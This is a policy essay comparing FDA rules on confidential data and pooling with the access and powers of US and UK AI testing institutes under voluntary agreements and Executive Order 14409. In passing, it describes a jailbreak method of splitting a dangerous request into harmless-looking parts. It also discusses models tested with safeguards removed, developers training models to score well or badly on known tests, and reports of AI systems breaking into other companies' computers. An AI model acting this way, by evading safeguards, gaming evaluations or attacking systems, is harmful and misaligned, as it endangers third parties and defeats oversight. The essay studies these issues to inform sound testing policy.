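A reviewer's departure can undo finished work. Berndt, Gottschalk and Strobeck (2005), in *Opportunities for Improving the Drug Development Process*, interviewed 49 people in industry and eight senior FDA officials. Companies complained that when a reviewer left, they often had to reopen questions already settled with the agency, and some wanted a formal handover. But a few reviews had sped up after a very senior reviewer with idiosyncratic scientific views retired. Long experience can entrench mistakes as well as correct them, and a newcomer may have good reason to reopen an old decision.

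In 2025 the FDA's centres for drugs and for biological products had their largest net staff losses on record for a single fiscal year. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026) reports that the losses exceeded the gains of the previous two years, and that cuts across the agency affected more than 3,000 people. Reviews kept their usual pace, but that is little evidence about safety. If the remaining staff missed more dangers, the evidence might not appear for years.

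Vid Desai, a former chief information officer at the FDA, estimates in *Insider Views on the FDA's Evolving Relationship with AI* (Borfitz, 2026) that submissions have doubled in 20 years and will probably double again in the next 20. Khushboo Sharma, a former deputy director in the office that reviews new drugs, is also quoted there, warning that "you can't train a generation of reviewers overnight."

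### Institutional memory

An agency can retain knowledge that none of its current staff have, if former staff wrote it down and others can find it. This institutional memory matters more for pooling than any one reviewer's experience, because no reviewer can read every firm's applications.

A senior official told Berndt and colleagues that minutes of meetings with companies should explain why the FDA made a decision, not just what it decided. Without the reasons, later staff would struggle to apply the decision to other drugs. If the minutes record only that the FDA asked for a longer trial, a new reviewer cannot tell whether the concern was about that molecule, its dose or every drug of its kind. The next company should face the same request only in the last case.

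Knowledge also has to move between departments. Companies described the FDA's review divisions, each responsible for certain diseases, as a "cottage industry" with widely differing habits. *An FDA Report Card*, a study of nearly 200 products by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, also found large differences in speed across 12 divisions. If the cancer and skin divisions rarely talk, they could miss a harm that shows up in both a cancer drug and a skin drug. M. Khair ElZarrad, another former official quoted by Borfitz, said one of his best experiences at the FDA was when people held posts in the drug and device centres at the same time.

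Berndt and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first was a board of company, agency and outside scientists that would re-examine completed and abandoned drug projects. This would have given reviewers some of the feedback they lack. The second was a database that would let companies learn about safety problems in failed programmes without exposing trade secrets.

The FDA is now trying to make its records easier to search. *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026) describes Elsa, an AI tool for FDA staff, and HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 data sources. Officials said that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information from guidance, past decisions and submissions. Staff can now query the data without uploading documents by hand, and the system is meant to show where each answer came from.

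Quicker retrieval could leave reviewers more time to think, or managers could use the time saved to shorten reviews. It does not replace judgement, and recognising a bad trial still takes someone who has read many of them. Steven Musser, a senior FDA scientist, warned that an AI tool may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three found it safe without considering which studies were better. The tool's answers can also change from one query to the next.

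Past files can also, in principle, help predict which products will later be recalled. Most medical devices that need FDA clearance reach the American market because they resemble a device already on sale. Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles (2024), in *Harmonizing Safety and Speed*, cite a finding that 11 percent of devices cleared this way between 2003 and 2018 later had one of the two more serious types of recall. They used more than 31,000 past submissions to build a model that estimates a new device's risk of recall from what the FDA knows when the application arrives. The model then recommends clearing the device, rejecting it or sending it to a committee for closer study.

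Application files may be less useful for predicting problems with the riskiest devices. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that more than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the past decade had serious recalls. Recalls were more common for some types of device, but the researchers found no major, consistent link between recalls and what was known before approval. If that is right, even a reviewer who remembered every earlier application would often have been unable to tell which devices would be recalled.

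## May a regulator use one firm's secrets when judging another's product?

A reviewer who remembers a danger from one company's file can publish that company's data (disclosure), treat the data as proof that a rival's product is safe (reliance), or let the data change the questions they ask the rival (learning). American drug law restricts disclosure and reliance in detail but does little to restrict learning, which is what pooling mostly needs. Agreements between governments and AI developers could be stricter.

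### What the FDA may disclose

Federal drug law, 21 U.S.C. 331(j), forbids anyone to reveal trade secrets about methods or processes that the FDA obtained under its main powers, or to use them for personal advantage. It allows disclosure to officers and employees of the FDA's parent department, so one reviewer may share them with another. The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, applies to all federal employees and also covers confidential commercial information, but it punishes only disclosures that no law authorises.

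The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request government records but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. *AI At The FDA* (Chew, Hauke and Snyder, 2026) explains that under a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, information is confidential if a firm customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. That test does not depend on whether publication would protect patients. In a 1999 case, the consumer group Public Citizen sought files on drugs that the company Schering had abandoned, arguing that other firms might otherwise run the same risky trials. A federal appeals court held that this argument could not strengthen the case for disclosure.

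The FDA may disclose more about a drug as it moves toward approval. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) bars the agency from disclosing that a firm has applied to start human trials, unless the application's existence is already public. A similar rule, 21 CFR 314.430, covers applications to sell a drug. If the public knows of an application that the FDA has not yet approved, the agency may not release the data in it, but the commissioner may publish a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data to inform debate on a specific pending issue. After approval, the FDA can release summaries of the data, reports of side effects without patients' names, and its correspondence with the firm. Manufacturing methods and exact formulas generally stay secret.

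The same regulation seems to give the public access to data on some failed drugs. Once a firm gives up on an application, anyone may request the application's safety and effectiveness data unless the firm shows extraordinary circumstances. But if the public never learned of the application, the data stay confidential.

Since 2025 the FDA has tried to publish more. When it cannot approve a drug in its current form, it sends the firm a complete response letter that explains why. In September 2025 the agency released 89 such letters for applications that were still pending or that firms had withdrawn. *CRLs Today, (Potential) Lawsuits Tomorrow* (Dickos, Butler and Wicks, 2025) argued that this might breach 314.430. The FDA had blacked out manufacturing problems but left in most of its criticisms of trial design and statistics, which the paper said could show competitors how to avoid the same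 mistakes. That would hurt the firm that received the letter commercially, but it could also spare patients from another badly designed trial.

Firms reveal little of this themselves. FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases gave only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons (14 percent), according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. Former commissioner Scott Gottlieb said he decided against publishing the letters because of the staff time needed to black out secrets, not because industry objected.

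In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed manufacturer, and the agency paused the releases. It confirmed the pause in July, then resumed publication days later. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that publication seemed to have stopped again by November. One lawyer quoted in RAPS's *FDA's real-time release of CRLs may violate law* (2026) said that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the agency's own regulations. The FDA could change those regulations, and RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* reported in July that the agency planned a rule to enable such releases.

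Part of the dispute is over who owns the agency's reasoning. *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?*, a newsletter essay, points out that the FDA removed what it considered the firms' proprietary information but kept much of its advice on trial design. This matters for pooling because a reviewer's advice to one firm may draw on many other firms' files. If that advice counts as the recipient's secret, the agency cannot easily share what it has learned.

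### When the FDA may rely on another firm's studies

Reliance saves a later applicant from repeating research. Suppose one company sells a drug as a daily pill and another wants to sell the same ingredient as a monthly injection. Under section 505(b)(2) of the drug law, the second company can support its application partly with studies it did not run and has no permission to use. It might rely on the FDA's earlier finding that the ingredient is safe, and run new trials only on what differs, such as the dose and the reaction at the injection site. Makers of generic copies rely on the original even more, since they mainly have to show that their version is equivalent. The FDA allows both kinds of reliance without disclosing the first company's confidential data to the later applicant.

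Congress delays this kind of reliance to preserve the incentive to run trials. When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, rivals generally must wait five years to submit an application that relies on it, or four if they challenge a patent. If a new use or form of an older drug required new clinical trials, the FDA must wait three years before approving a rival's application for the same change. It must wait 12 years before approving a close copy of a biological product, such as an antibody. During any of these periods, a rival can still run a full set of its own trials.

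Firms can also consent to a regulator relying on their data when it judges another firm's product. An ingredient supplier may put its data in a drug master file and authorise its customers to cite the file in their applications. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the supplier does not have to show customers the contents. The FDA usually reads the file only when reviewing an application that cites it.

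The law on medical devices comes closer to letting the FDA learn from one firm's data when it judges another's product. Under 21 U.S.C. 360j(h)(4), six years after approving a high-risk device, the FDA may use the safety and effectiveness data from that device's application to approve another device, set a performance standard, or decide how strictly to regulate another device. Before 1997, the agency had to wait until a year after it had approved the fourth device of a kind. Trade secrets remain off limits even after six years, but the FDA may immediately use the public summary it issues for each device.

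The device rule could delay a requirement for a whole class of devices. If detailed data from one company's heart valve revealed a weakness common to all such valves, the FDA might have to wait before using those data as the formal basis for a standard. But the rule covers only the decisions it lists, and asking another manufacturer for a test is not one of them.

### Why the law leaves room for learning

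Drug law contains no comparable list. Exclusivity limits when rivals may submit applications and when the FDA may approve them, but it does not require reviewers to ignore a danger they saw elsewhere. Section 331(j) lets them discuss even trade secrets with colleagues. The 2007 law described earlier goes further by letting the FDA order a study of one drug based on what it knows about a related drug.

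Chew and colleagues, who are lawyers, report that Elsa, the FDA's AI assistant, does not train on data from regulated firms. Reviewers can still use it to summarise and compare documents. The lawyers warn that questions typed into such tools, and the answers, may contain secrets and spread further within the agency than the original file did. They advise firms to disclose no more proprietary detail than necessary, which could leave reviewers with less to compare.

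### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered whether a regulator takes property when it publishes a firm's test data or uses the data to judge a rival's application.

Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its applications. A 1978 law let the EPA consider such data when another firm applied, and disclose much of it to the public. A trial court blocked the law, finding that it gave Monsanto's competitors "a free ride".

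The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. But it held that the EPA would take Monsanto's property only if the company had invested based on a reasonable expectation that the agency would keep its data secret or would not use them to judge other firms' products. The Court therefore looked at what protections the law provided when Monsanto submitted each set of data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Would use or disclosure be a taking? |
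|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about how the EPA could use or disclose the data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | No disclosure, and no use for rivals without consent, if the data were trade secrets | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new ingredients, but broad public access to safety data | No, if the EPA kept to those terms |

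The Court treated registration as a bargain. After 1978 Monsanto knew the terms and could have kept its data secret by selling only abroad. By submitting the data, it accepted those terms in return for access to the American market. Before 1972, the Trade Secrets Act punished officials for unauthorised disclosure, but the Court did not regard that as a promise that Congress would never authorise disclosure. Between 1972 and 1978, Congress gave an explicit guarantee, and Monsanto could reasonably rely on it.

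The Court did not stop the EPA from using or disclosing even the data from the guarantee period. Monsanto's remedy was compensation, which it had to seek first from the rival that benefited, through arbitration, before claiming any shortfall from the government. The Court also accepted that helping later applicants served a public purpose, because it avoided costly duplicate research and let more firms compete.

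Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the earliest data. She thought a criminal law against disclosure gave firms at least as good a reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 statute did. She also distinguished publication from use inside the agency, because internal use might help a domestic rival but would not affect Monsanto's position in foreign markets. On internal use, she wanted the trial court to find out more about what Monsanto had expected.

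The case concerned disclosure and reliance, but two of the Court's footnotes bear directly on learning. In one, the Court explained that the EPA does not violate the Trade Secrets Act by considering one applicant's data when it reviews another's application, since this reveals nothing. In the other, the Court discussed a regulator that publishes evidence of a product's harmful side effects. The maker may lose sales, but only because buyers now value the product less, so the Court said this loss cannot count as the taking of a trade secret. A taking requires harm to the firm's competitive edge, for instance by helping a rival register its product or improve its technology.

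By this reasoning, a regulator that learns of a danger from one firm's file may demand more tests from another, because this adds to the second firm's work rather than reducing it. It is less clear whether the regulator may ask questions that steer the second firm away from an expensive mistake, because the first firm paid to discover that mistake and its rival would avoid it for free.

### A liver risk in a rival's file

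Suppose firm A is secretly testing a drug that contains an unusual chemical group. Of the 1,000 people who took it, four met the criteria of Hy's Law, the warning sign described earlier. That rate implies about one severe liver injury for every 2,500 patients. Firm B asks to begin trials of a different drug with the same chemical group, and the same reviewer handles both files.

The reviewer may ask B to test participants' blood weekly instead of monthly, to exclude people with liver disease, and to stop treatment if enzymes rise above a set level. The FDA could also ask for another animal study before the trial begins. These measures produce evidence about B's own drug, so the agency does not rely on A's data to approve it.

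Refusing to approve B's drug because of A's data would be much harder to defend. Chew and colleagues note that an agency must give reasons for its decisions and support them with an adequate record. B could fairly object that it cannot answer evidence it has never seen. A's drug might also harm the liver because of a part of its molecule that B's drug lacks. It would be better to require data from B and base the decision on those data. That takes longer, but it tests whether B's drug poses the same danger.

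The reviewer may tell B that the agency is concerned about liver injury and may cite published research on the chemical group. The reviewer may not reveal that A's drug harmed four people or, if A's programme is secret, that another company is testing such a drug. King & Spalding's *FDA publishes more than 200 complete response letters* notes that the FDA presumes the existence of an unapproved marketing application is itself confidential commercial information. If B already suspects that A is working on a similar molecule, it may still infer from an unexpected request for weekly liver tests that A's drug caused liver injury.

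The reviewer also has to distinguish a warning from technical help. If A had solved its problem by changing one part of the molecule, telling B about the change would give B a result that A had paid for. That would be much closer than a warning to the loss of competitive advantage that concerned the Court in *Monsanto*.

The FDA may publish guidance asking all firms to monitor the liver closely when they test drugs with this chemical group, as long as the wording doesn't identify A. If it later approves A's drug, it can publish a summary of the safety data. If A's application is public but still undecided, the commissioner may release selected safety findings, for instance before a meeting of outside advisers. But if A abandons the drug before anyone outside the firm and the FDA hears of it, general guidance may be the only way to warn other firms.

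Combining data from several firms doesn't always hide each firm's results. Suppose B's trials go ahead and the FDA reports six liver cases among 3,000 people who took drugs of this type. If only A and B make such drugs, A can subtract its own four cases and 1,000 participants to learn that B had two cases among 2,000. With ten firms, A could work out only the total for the other nine. The same arithmetic would apply to AI, where only a few companies develop the most advanced models.

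### Confidentiality terms for AI testing

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models. Section 3(b)(ii) makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, "use, and nondisclosure".

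The word "use" could make these terms stricter than drug law. Section 331(j) forbids people to use trade secrets for their own advantage, and the Trade Secrets Act forbids disclosure. Neither prevents an official from using one firm's information to protect the public from another firm's product. The order does not define the restrictions on use. They might only stop the government from copying a model or putting it to unrelated work, or they might allow officials to use what they learn from a model only to assess that model.

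Other parts of the order fit the narrower restriction better. Section 3(a) calls for classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which the framework covers a model. Officials could hardly choose a sensible threshold without comparing models from different developers. The section also lets them share assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, though classification may limit what they share for reasons unrelated to trade secrets.

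The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so developers would have to get their protection from the agreements they sign. They have bargaining power, because section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for compulsory licensing, and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse access.

Little is public about the terms of existing agreements on this point. In August 2024 the US institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, for access to major new models before and after release. The announcement described joint research and feedback on safety, but not whether the institute could use results from one company's model when testing another's. Some comparison has been possible. Later that year, the US and UK institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude and published its results beside those of OpenAI models that were already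 available. This is weaker evidence about comparisons with unreleased models, where developers have more to lose.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. It does not forbid them to use what they learn from one company's information when they examine another's model. Confidentiality also does not release them from their duties to exchange information and warn of dangers.

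But Article 78 could also limit pooling. Authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary to assess risks and exercise their powers, and they must delete the data once they no longer need them for the purpose for which they were collected. If that purpose is to check one model, officials may have to delete the results before they test another developer's model and learn why the results mattered. The FDA's antidepressant analysis included trials that the agency had reviewed up to three years earlier. AI developers often withdraw old models, so a regulator that deleted its records might be unable to repeat the tests. Authorities could reduce this risk by stating from the start that their purpose includes comparing models over time.

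### Could a contract forbid learning that drug law permits?

A single phrase in a testing agreement might be enough to stop government testers from using what they learn about one developer's model to test another's. Suppose they find that they can get past the safeguards on developer A's model by splitting a dangerous request into several harmless-looking ones. They have reason to try the same method on developer B's model, much as a drug reviewer who saw signs of liver damage in one firm's data would ask another firm for liver tests. But if their agreement lets them use information from A's test "solely to evaluate A's model", trying the method on B's could be a breach.

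Such a clause would also be hard to obey. The same people may test both models, and they cannot forget what worked on the first. Some commercial agreements address this with a residuals clause, which lets people use general knowledge they remember. A similar clause would protect the testers, but it would be a poor basis for pooling because systematic comparison requires written records.

Developers have good reasons to want some limits on how governments use their secrets. A tester might later work for a competitor, or a government might be tempted to exploit an unreleased model's abilities. Knowing how to defeat a model's safeguards also helps people cause harm, whereas knowing that a drug damages the liver seldom does. Each additional person who learns such a method makes a leak more likely, so secrecy can protect the public as well as the developer.

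*Monsanto* shows why a broad promise of exclusive use might cause problems later. An institute that made such a promise to win access would put a developer in roughly the position Monsanto held between 1972 and 1978. If Congress later told the institute to pool the test results, the developer might demand compensation. Its claim would be weaker than Monsanto's in one respect, because Monsanto paid for its own studies, whereas the institute runs many of the tests itself with public money. But an agreement can define test results as the developer's confidential information no matter who produced them. A developer that felt cheated might also withhold its next model instead of suing.

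Congress could avoid the problem for future models by making access a condition of release and stating in advance how the government may use the results. But courts might not accept every such bargain. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop. It contrasted raisins with the dangerous pesticides in *Monsanto*. Mandatory AI testing would therefore be easier to defend if the government showed that the models covered are dangerous.

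A voluntary agreement can protect developers and still let testers use what they learn from one model to test others, if it has separate rules for disclosure, competitive use and safety testing. It could forbid testers to reveal A's identity or methods, and forbid anyone to use A's information to build a competing product. It could also expressly allow testers to try an attack found on A's model on other models. If the attack worked on B's model, the testers would tell B about the weakness and would not need to mention A. The institute should get A's permission for this reuse before A hands over its model, because A's expectations at that time would matter most in any later dispute.

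## What access do government AI testing institutes get?

Neither the American nor the British AI testing institute can compel a developer to hand over a model, so both depend on what developers agree to provide. Developers had given the American institute enough access to complete more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. But politics can disrupt these arrangements. In September 2026 the White House asked two American developers to keep new models from the British testers. By November the American institute had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

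### The American agreements

CAISI, the American institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described these memoranda of understanding as not legally binding. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart on safety feedback to the companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

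The institute could not take a developer to court for withholding a model, but developers have other reasons to cooperate. Government experts know things about weapons and espionage that companies do not, and a company that refuses may invite stricter rules. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

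In May 2026 the institute announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the parties had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In 2024 NIST had described the purpose as safety research across a range of risks, but in 2026 it emphasised national security and said the agreements would help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". Testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons fits either purpose, but testing whether a chatbot encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves would fit the newer one less well.

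Some of the 40 evaluations were of advanced models that developers had not yet released, so the institute has information that rival developers lack. But the total doesn't show how many models came from each developer, or whether staff ran the same tests on all of them. The institute would learn much less about shared dangers from running 40 unrelated tests than from running the same ten on every developer's model.

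### Models with their safeguards removed

Developers often give the institute models with reduced or removed safeguards. These safeguards include filters that block a model's answers and training that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. When safeguards are in place, testers may be unable to tell whether a model cannot do something or is refusing to do it.

Suppose model A can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses 80% of requests, while model B can complete 30 and refuses 10%. With safeguards on, A would complete about 12 tasks and B about 27. A would look safer, even though it would be more capable in the hands of anyone who got past its refusals. If B's developer removed the safeguards for testing and A's did not, the scores would be 12 and 30, which would be even more misleading. Testers therefore need to examine every developer's model under the same conditions, much as the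 FDA needed every company to count suicidal events in the same way.

Testers also need the version the public will use, because its safeguards may be weak. An institute that receives only the version without safeguards can measure what the model can do, but not how easily a criminal could get around the public version's safeguards.

Evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies that the institute convenes. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which matters when the answer to a test question is secret. A government weapons scientist might see at once that a model's advice on building a weapon would work, when a software engineer may be unable to judge it.

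### Access under Executive Order 14409

The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) is a second route to early access, for models that are unusually good at hacking. The White House gave officials 60 days to design it. A model that scores above the threshold on the order's classified cyber benchmark is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

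A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that such tools might help.

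The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, two months before the public. The order does not settle whether officials may keep testing the model in March, while partners are using it.

Thirty days is also a maximum, and much less time than the six or ten months that the FDA allows itself for most reviews. It may be enough to measure what a model can usually do, but not to find what it does rarely. Suppose a model working on its own attacks an outside computer in one of every 10,000 tasks. Each task takes eight hours, and testers run 50 copies of the model at once. In 30 days they can complete:

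50 × 3 × 30 = 4,500 tasks

They then have about a 36 percent chance of seeing at least one attack, or about 10 percent if they have only a week. For a 95 percent chance, they would need about 30,000 tasks, which would take 333 copies running for the full 30 days. Doubling the number of copies helps as much as doubling the time, so a limit on computing power can restrict a test as severely as a deadline.

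Section 3(c) of the order bars compulsory licensing and any mandatory "preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Congress could still require a licence by law, and agencies could still use any powers they have under other laws. But the section gives officials no power to block a model because of its score on the benchmark.

CAISSI has no guaranteed place in this process. The order puts the Treasury, the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security in charge. They must consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October that CAISSI does play a role in the testing framework. The division of work matters for pooling because the NSA could end up with the cyber scores while CAISSI holds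 the results on other dangers. Someone would then need to see both sets of results to recognise that a model was both good at hacking and unusually willing to deceive its users.

### A framework the public cannot read

On 3 August, a White House official said the administration had finalised the voluntary cyber tests. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. The official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also did not disclose when companies would begin using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

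The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then federal agencies faced a lawsuit, amid allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had also criticised it.

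The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a hacker might learn from them which weaknesses worry the government. But these reasons do not cover the whole framework. Without revealing any test questions, the government could publish how long it keeps results, who may see them and whether it compares developers.

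### The British institute's access

Britain set up its institute, AISI, in 2023. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, leading developers have let it test models before release, but only voluntarily. How long a test lasts and what the testers may examine therefore depend on what each developer will accept. One developer might only let them send questions to the finished model, while another might switch off the safeguards or let them read the reasoning a model writes out as it works through a problem.

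Such differences would limit what the institute could learn by pooling. If four developers let testers read these notes and a fifth refused, staff could look for signs of deception in those four models, but they could compare all five only on tests that every developer allowed.

The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. Money is therefore less of a constraint for AISI, but the companies Britain most needs to test are largely American, so AISI's access also depends on the US government.

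### The US request to withhold models

That access began to fail in September 2026. On 9 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. Some in Britain feared that the US government would become the only one to review the most advanced AI.

Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had all launched on 22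 September.

The White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The policy has some logic, because a model that is good at hacking may find flaws in government computers, and each additional organisation that holds it increases the risk of theft.

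But even a short delay could prevent the British testers from examining a model before launch. If the American review takes until launch day, they can examine only the version sold to the public, with its safeguards on, and any warning they give will come too late to affect the launch. Anthropic did not give the institute even that access to Mythos 5.1, which it said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" while the company worked with the government to expand access.

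The missing models were also among the newest. A pooled analysis can often still be reliable when data are missing by chance, but these gaps covered the models most likely to have abilities that earlier ones lacked. The FDA would be in a similar position if it had every file on older antidepressants but couldn't see the files on new ones until they were on sale.

In October the US government reportedly reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, cited a Telegraph report that American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Neither President Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters, so the story relied on the Telegraph's reporting alone. Even if the report is accurate, developers are again allowed but not required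 to share their models, and the White House could repeat its request.

The episode also shows that the US government has more influence over developers than its voluntary framework suggests. Stan notes that, according to Bloomberg, the government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The government therefore has some power to act when a test goes badly. But CAISSI itself doesn't hold this power, and officials can use it for reasons unrelated to test results.

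### Who controls CAISSI?

CAISSI now stands for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the institute's third name in about three years. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The institute has also lost leaders and staff. In April 2026 it hired a director who was gone within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director.

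The institute has also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began to ask why. The institute's staff may still be testing models and telling developers what they find, but outsiders can no longer check whether its methods are sound or whether it treats companies equally.

In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the institute. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

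Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that the move could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official explained the move to The Information by saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

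Both sides have a point. An institute with no power needs access to someone who has it, and a warning about an unreleased model is of little use if it takes a month to reach the White House. But the same people would then be responsible for promoting American AI and for receiving warnings that an American model is dangerous. Cairncross's office had also asked developers not to give models to the British testers, who might otherwise have provided a second opinion.

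Like CAISI, the FDA is part of the executive branch, and presidents choose its commissioners. But the law requires companies to send the FDA their data whoever is in charge, and the agency must give reasons for its decisions, which courts can review. CAISI's agreements offer much less protection, since the administration has already renegotiated some of them and could do so again. Publishing reports would partly substitute for legal protection, because a finding is harder to suppress when people expect a report.

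### Should one agency set the standard and apply it?

The order lets the NSA's director both set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decide which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this weakens the framework's credibility because no outside experts can catch mistakes. It also points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so nobody can tell whether the government has chosen them fairly.

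The Federation, a policy research organisation, proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, while government agencies make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does. The extra step would take time, but these centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts.

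An agency can sometimes both set a standard and apply it, as the FDA does with its guidance on heart-rhythm risk. Companies and outside scientists can read that guidance, test it against new evidence and ask for changes, as they have. But the NSA's threshold is secret, so if it is too high, dangerous models could escape closer study without anyone outside the government noticing. Outside assessors with access to the secret tests could catch such an error.

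The proposed assessors would be more independent of developers than of the government. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on AI companies for money. But they do rely on government sponsors, and some already work with the agencies whose judgement they would check. They would be better placed to find a technical flaw in the benchmark than to resist political pressure over a particular model.

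### What happens after a bad result?

When CAISI finds a problem, its main remedy is to tell the developer and hope for what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". Other agencies can use the warning to protect government computers before the model spreads. Order 14409 also created a clearinghouse through which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. A test that reveals a model's skill at breaking into a certain kind of software could therefore lead to better software even if the developer doesn't change the model.

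The administration has begun to take a harder tone. In October 2026 a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report security incidents. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for reporting hacks, breaches and other problems. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, and a duty to report incidents would not by itself let the government stop a release after a bad test.

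The table compares these bodies' access and powers with the FDA's.

| Body | What it receives | For how long | From whom | What it can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Models before and after release, frequently with safeguards reduced or removed | As agreed with each developer | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Advise the developer and warn other agencies |
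| NSA and other agencies under Order 14409 | Models with advanced cyber abilities | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Developers that volunteer | Strengthen government systems and help choose who gets the model early, but not refuse a licence |
| AISI | Models before release | As agreed with each developer | Leading developers that volunteer, subject to pressure from the US government | Advise the developer and warn the British government |
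| FDA | Companies' trial results, manufacturing details and later reports of harm | Usually six or ten months for review, then monitoring for as long as the drug is on sale | Every company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States | Refuse approval, or require a warning or further studies |

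## What have AI testing institutes learned by comparing developers?

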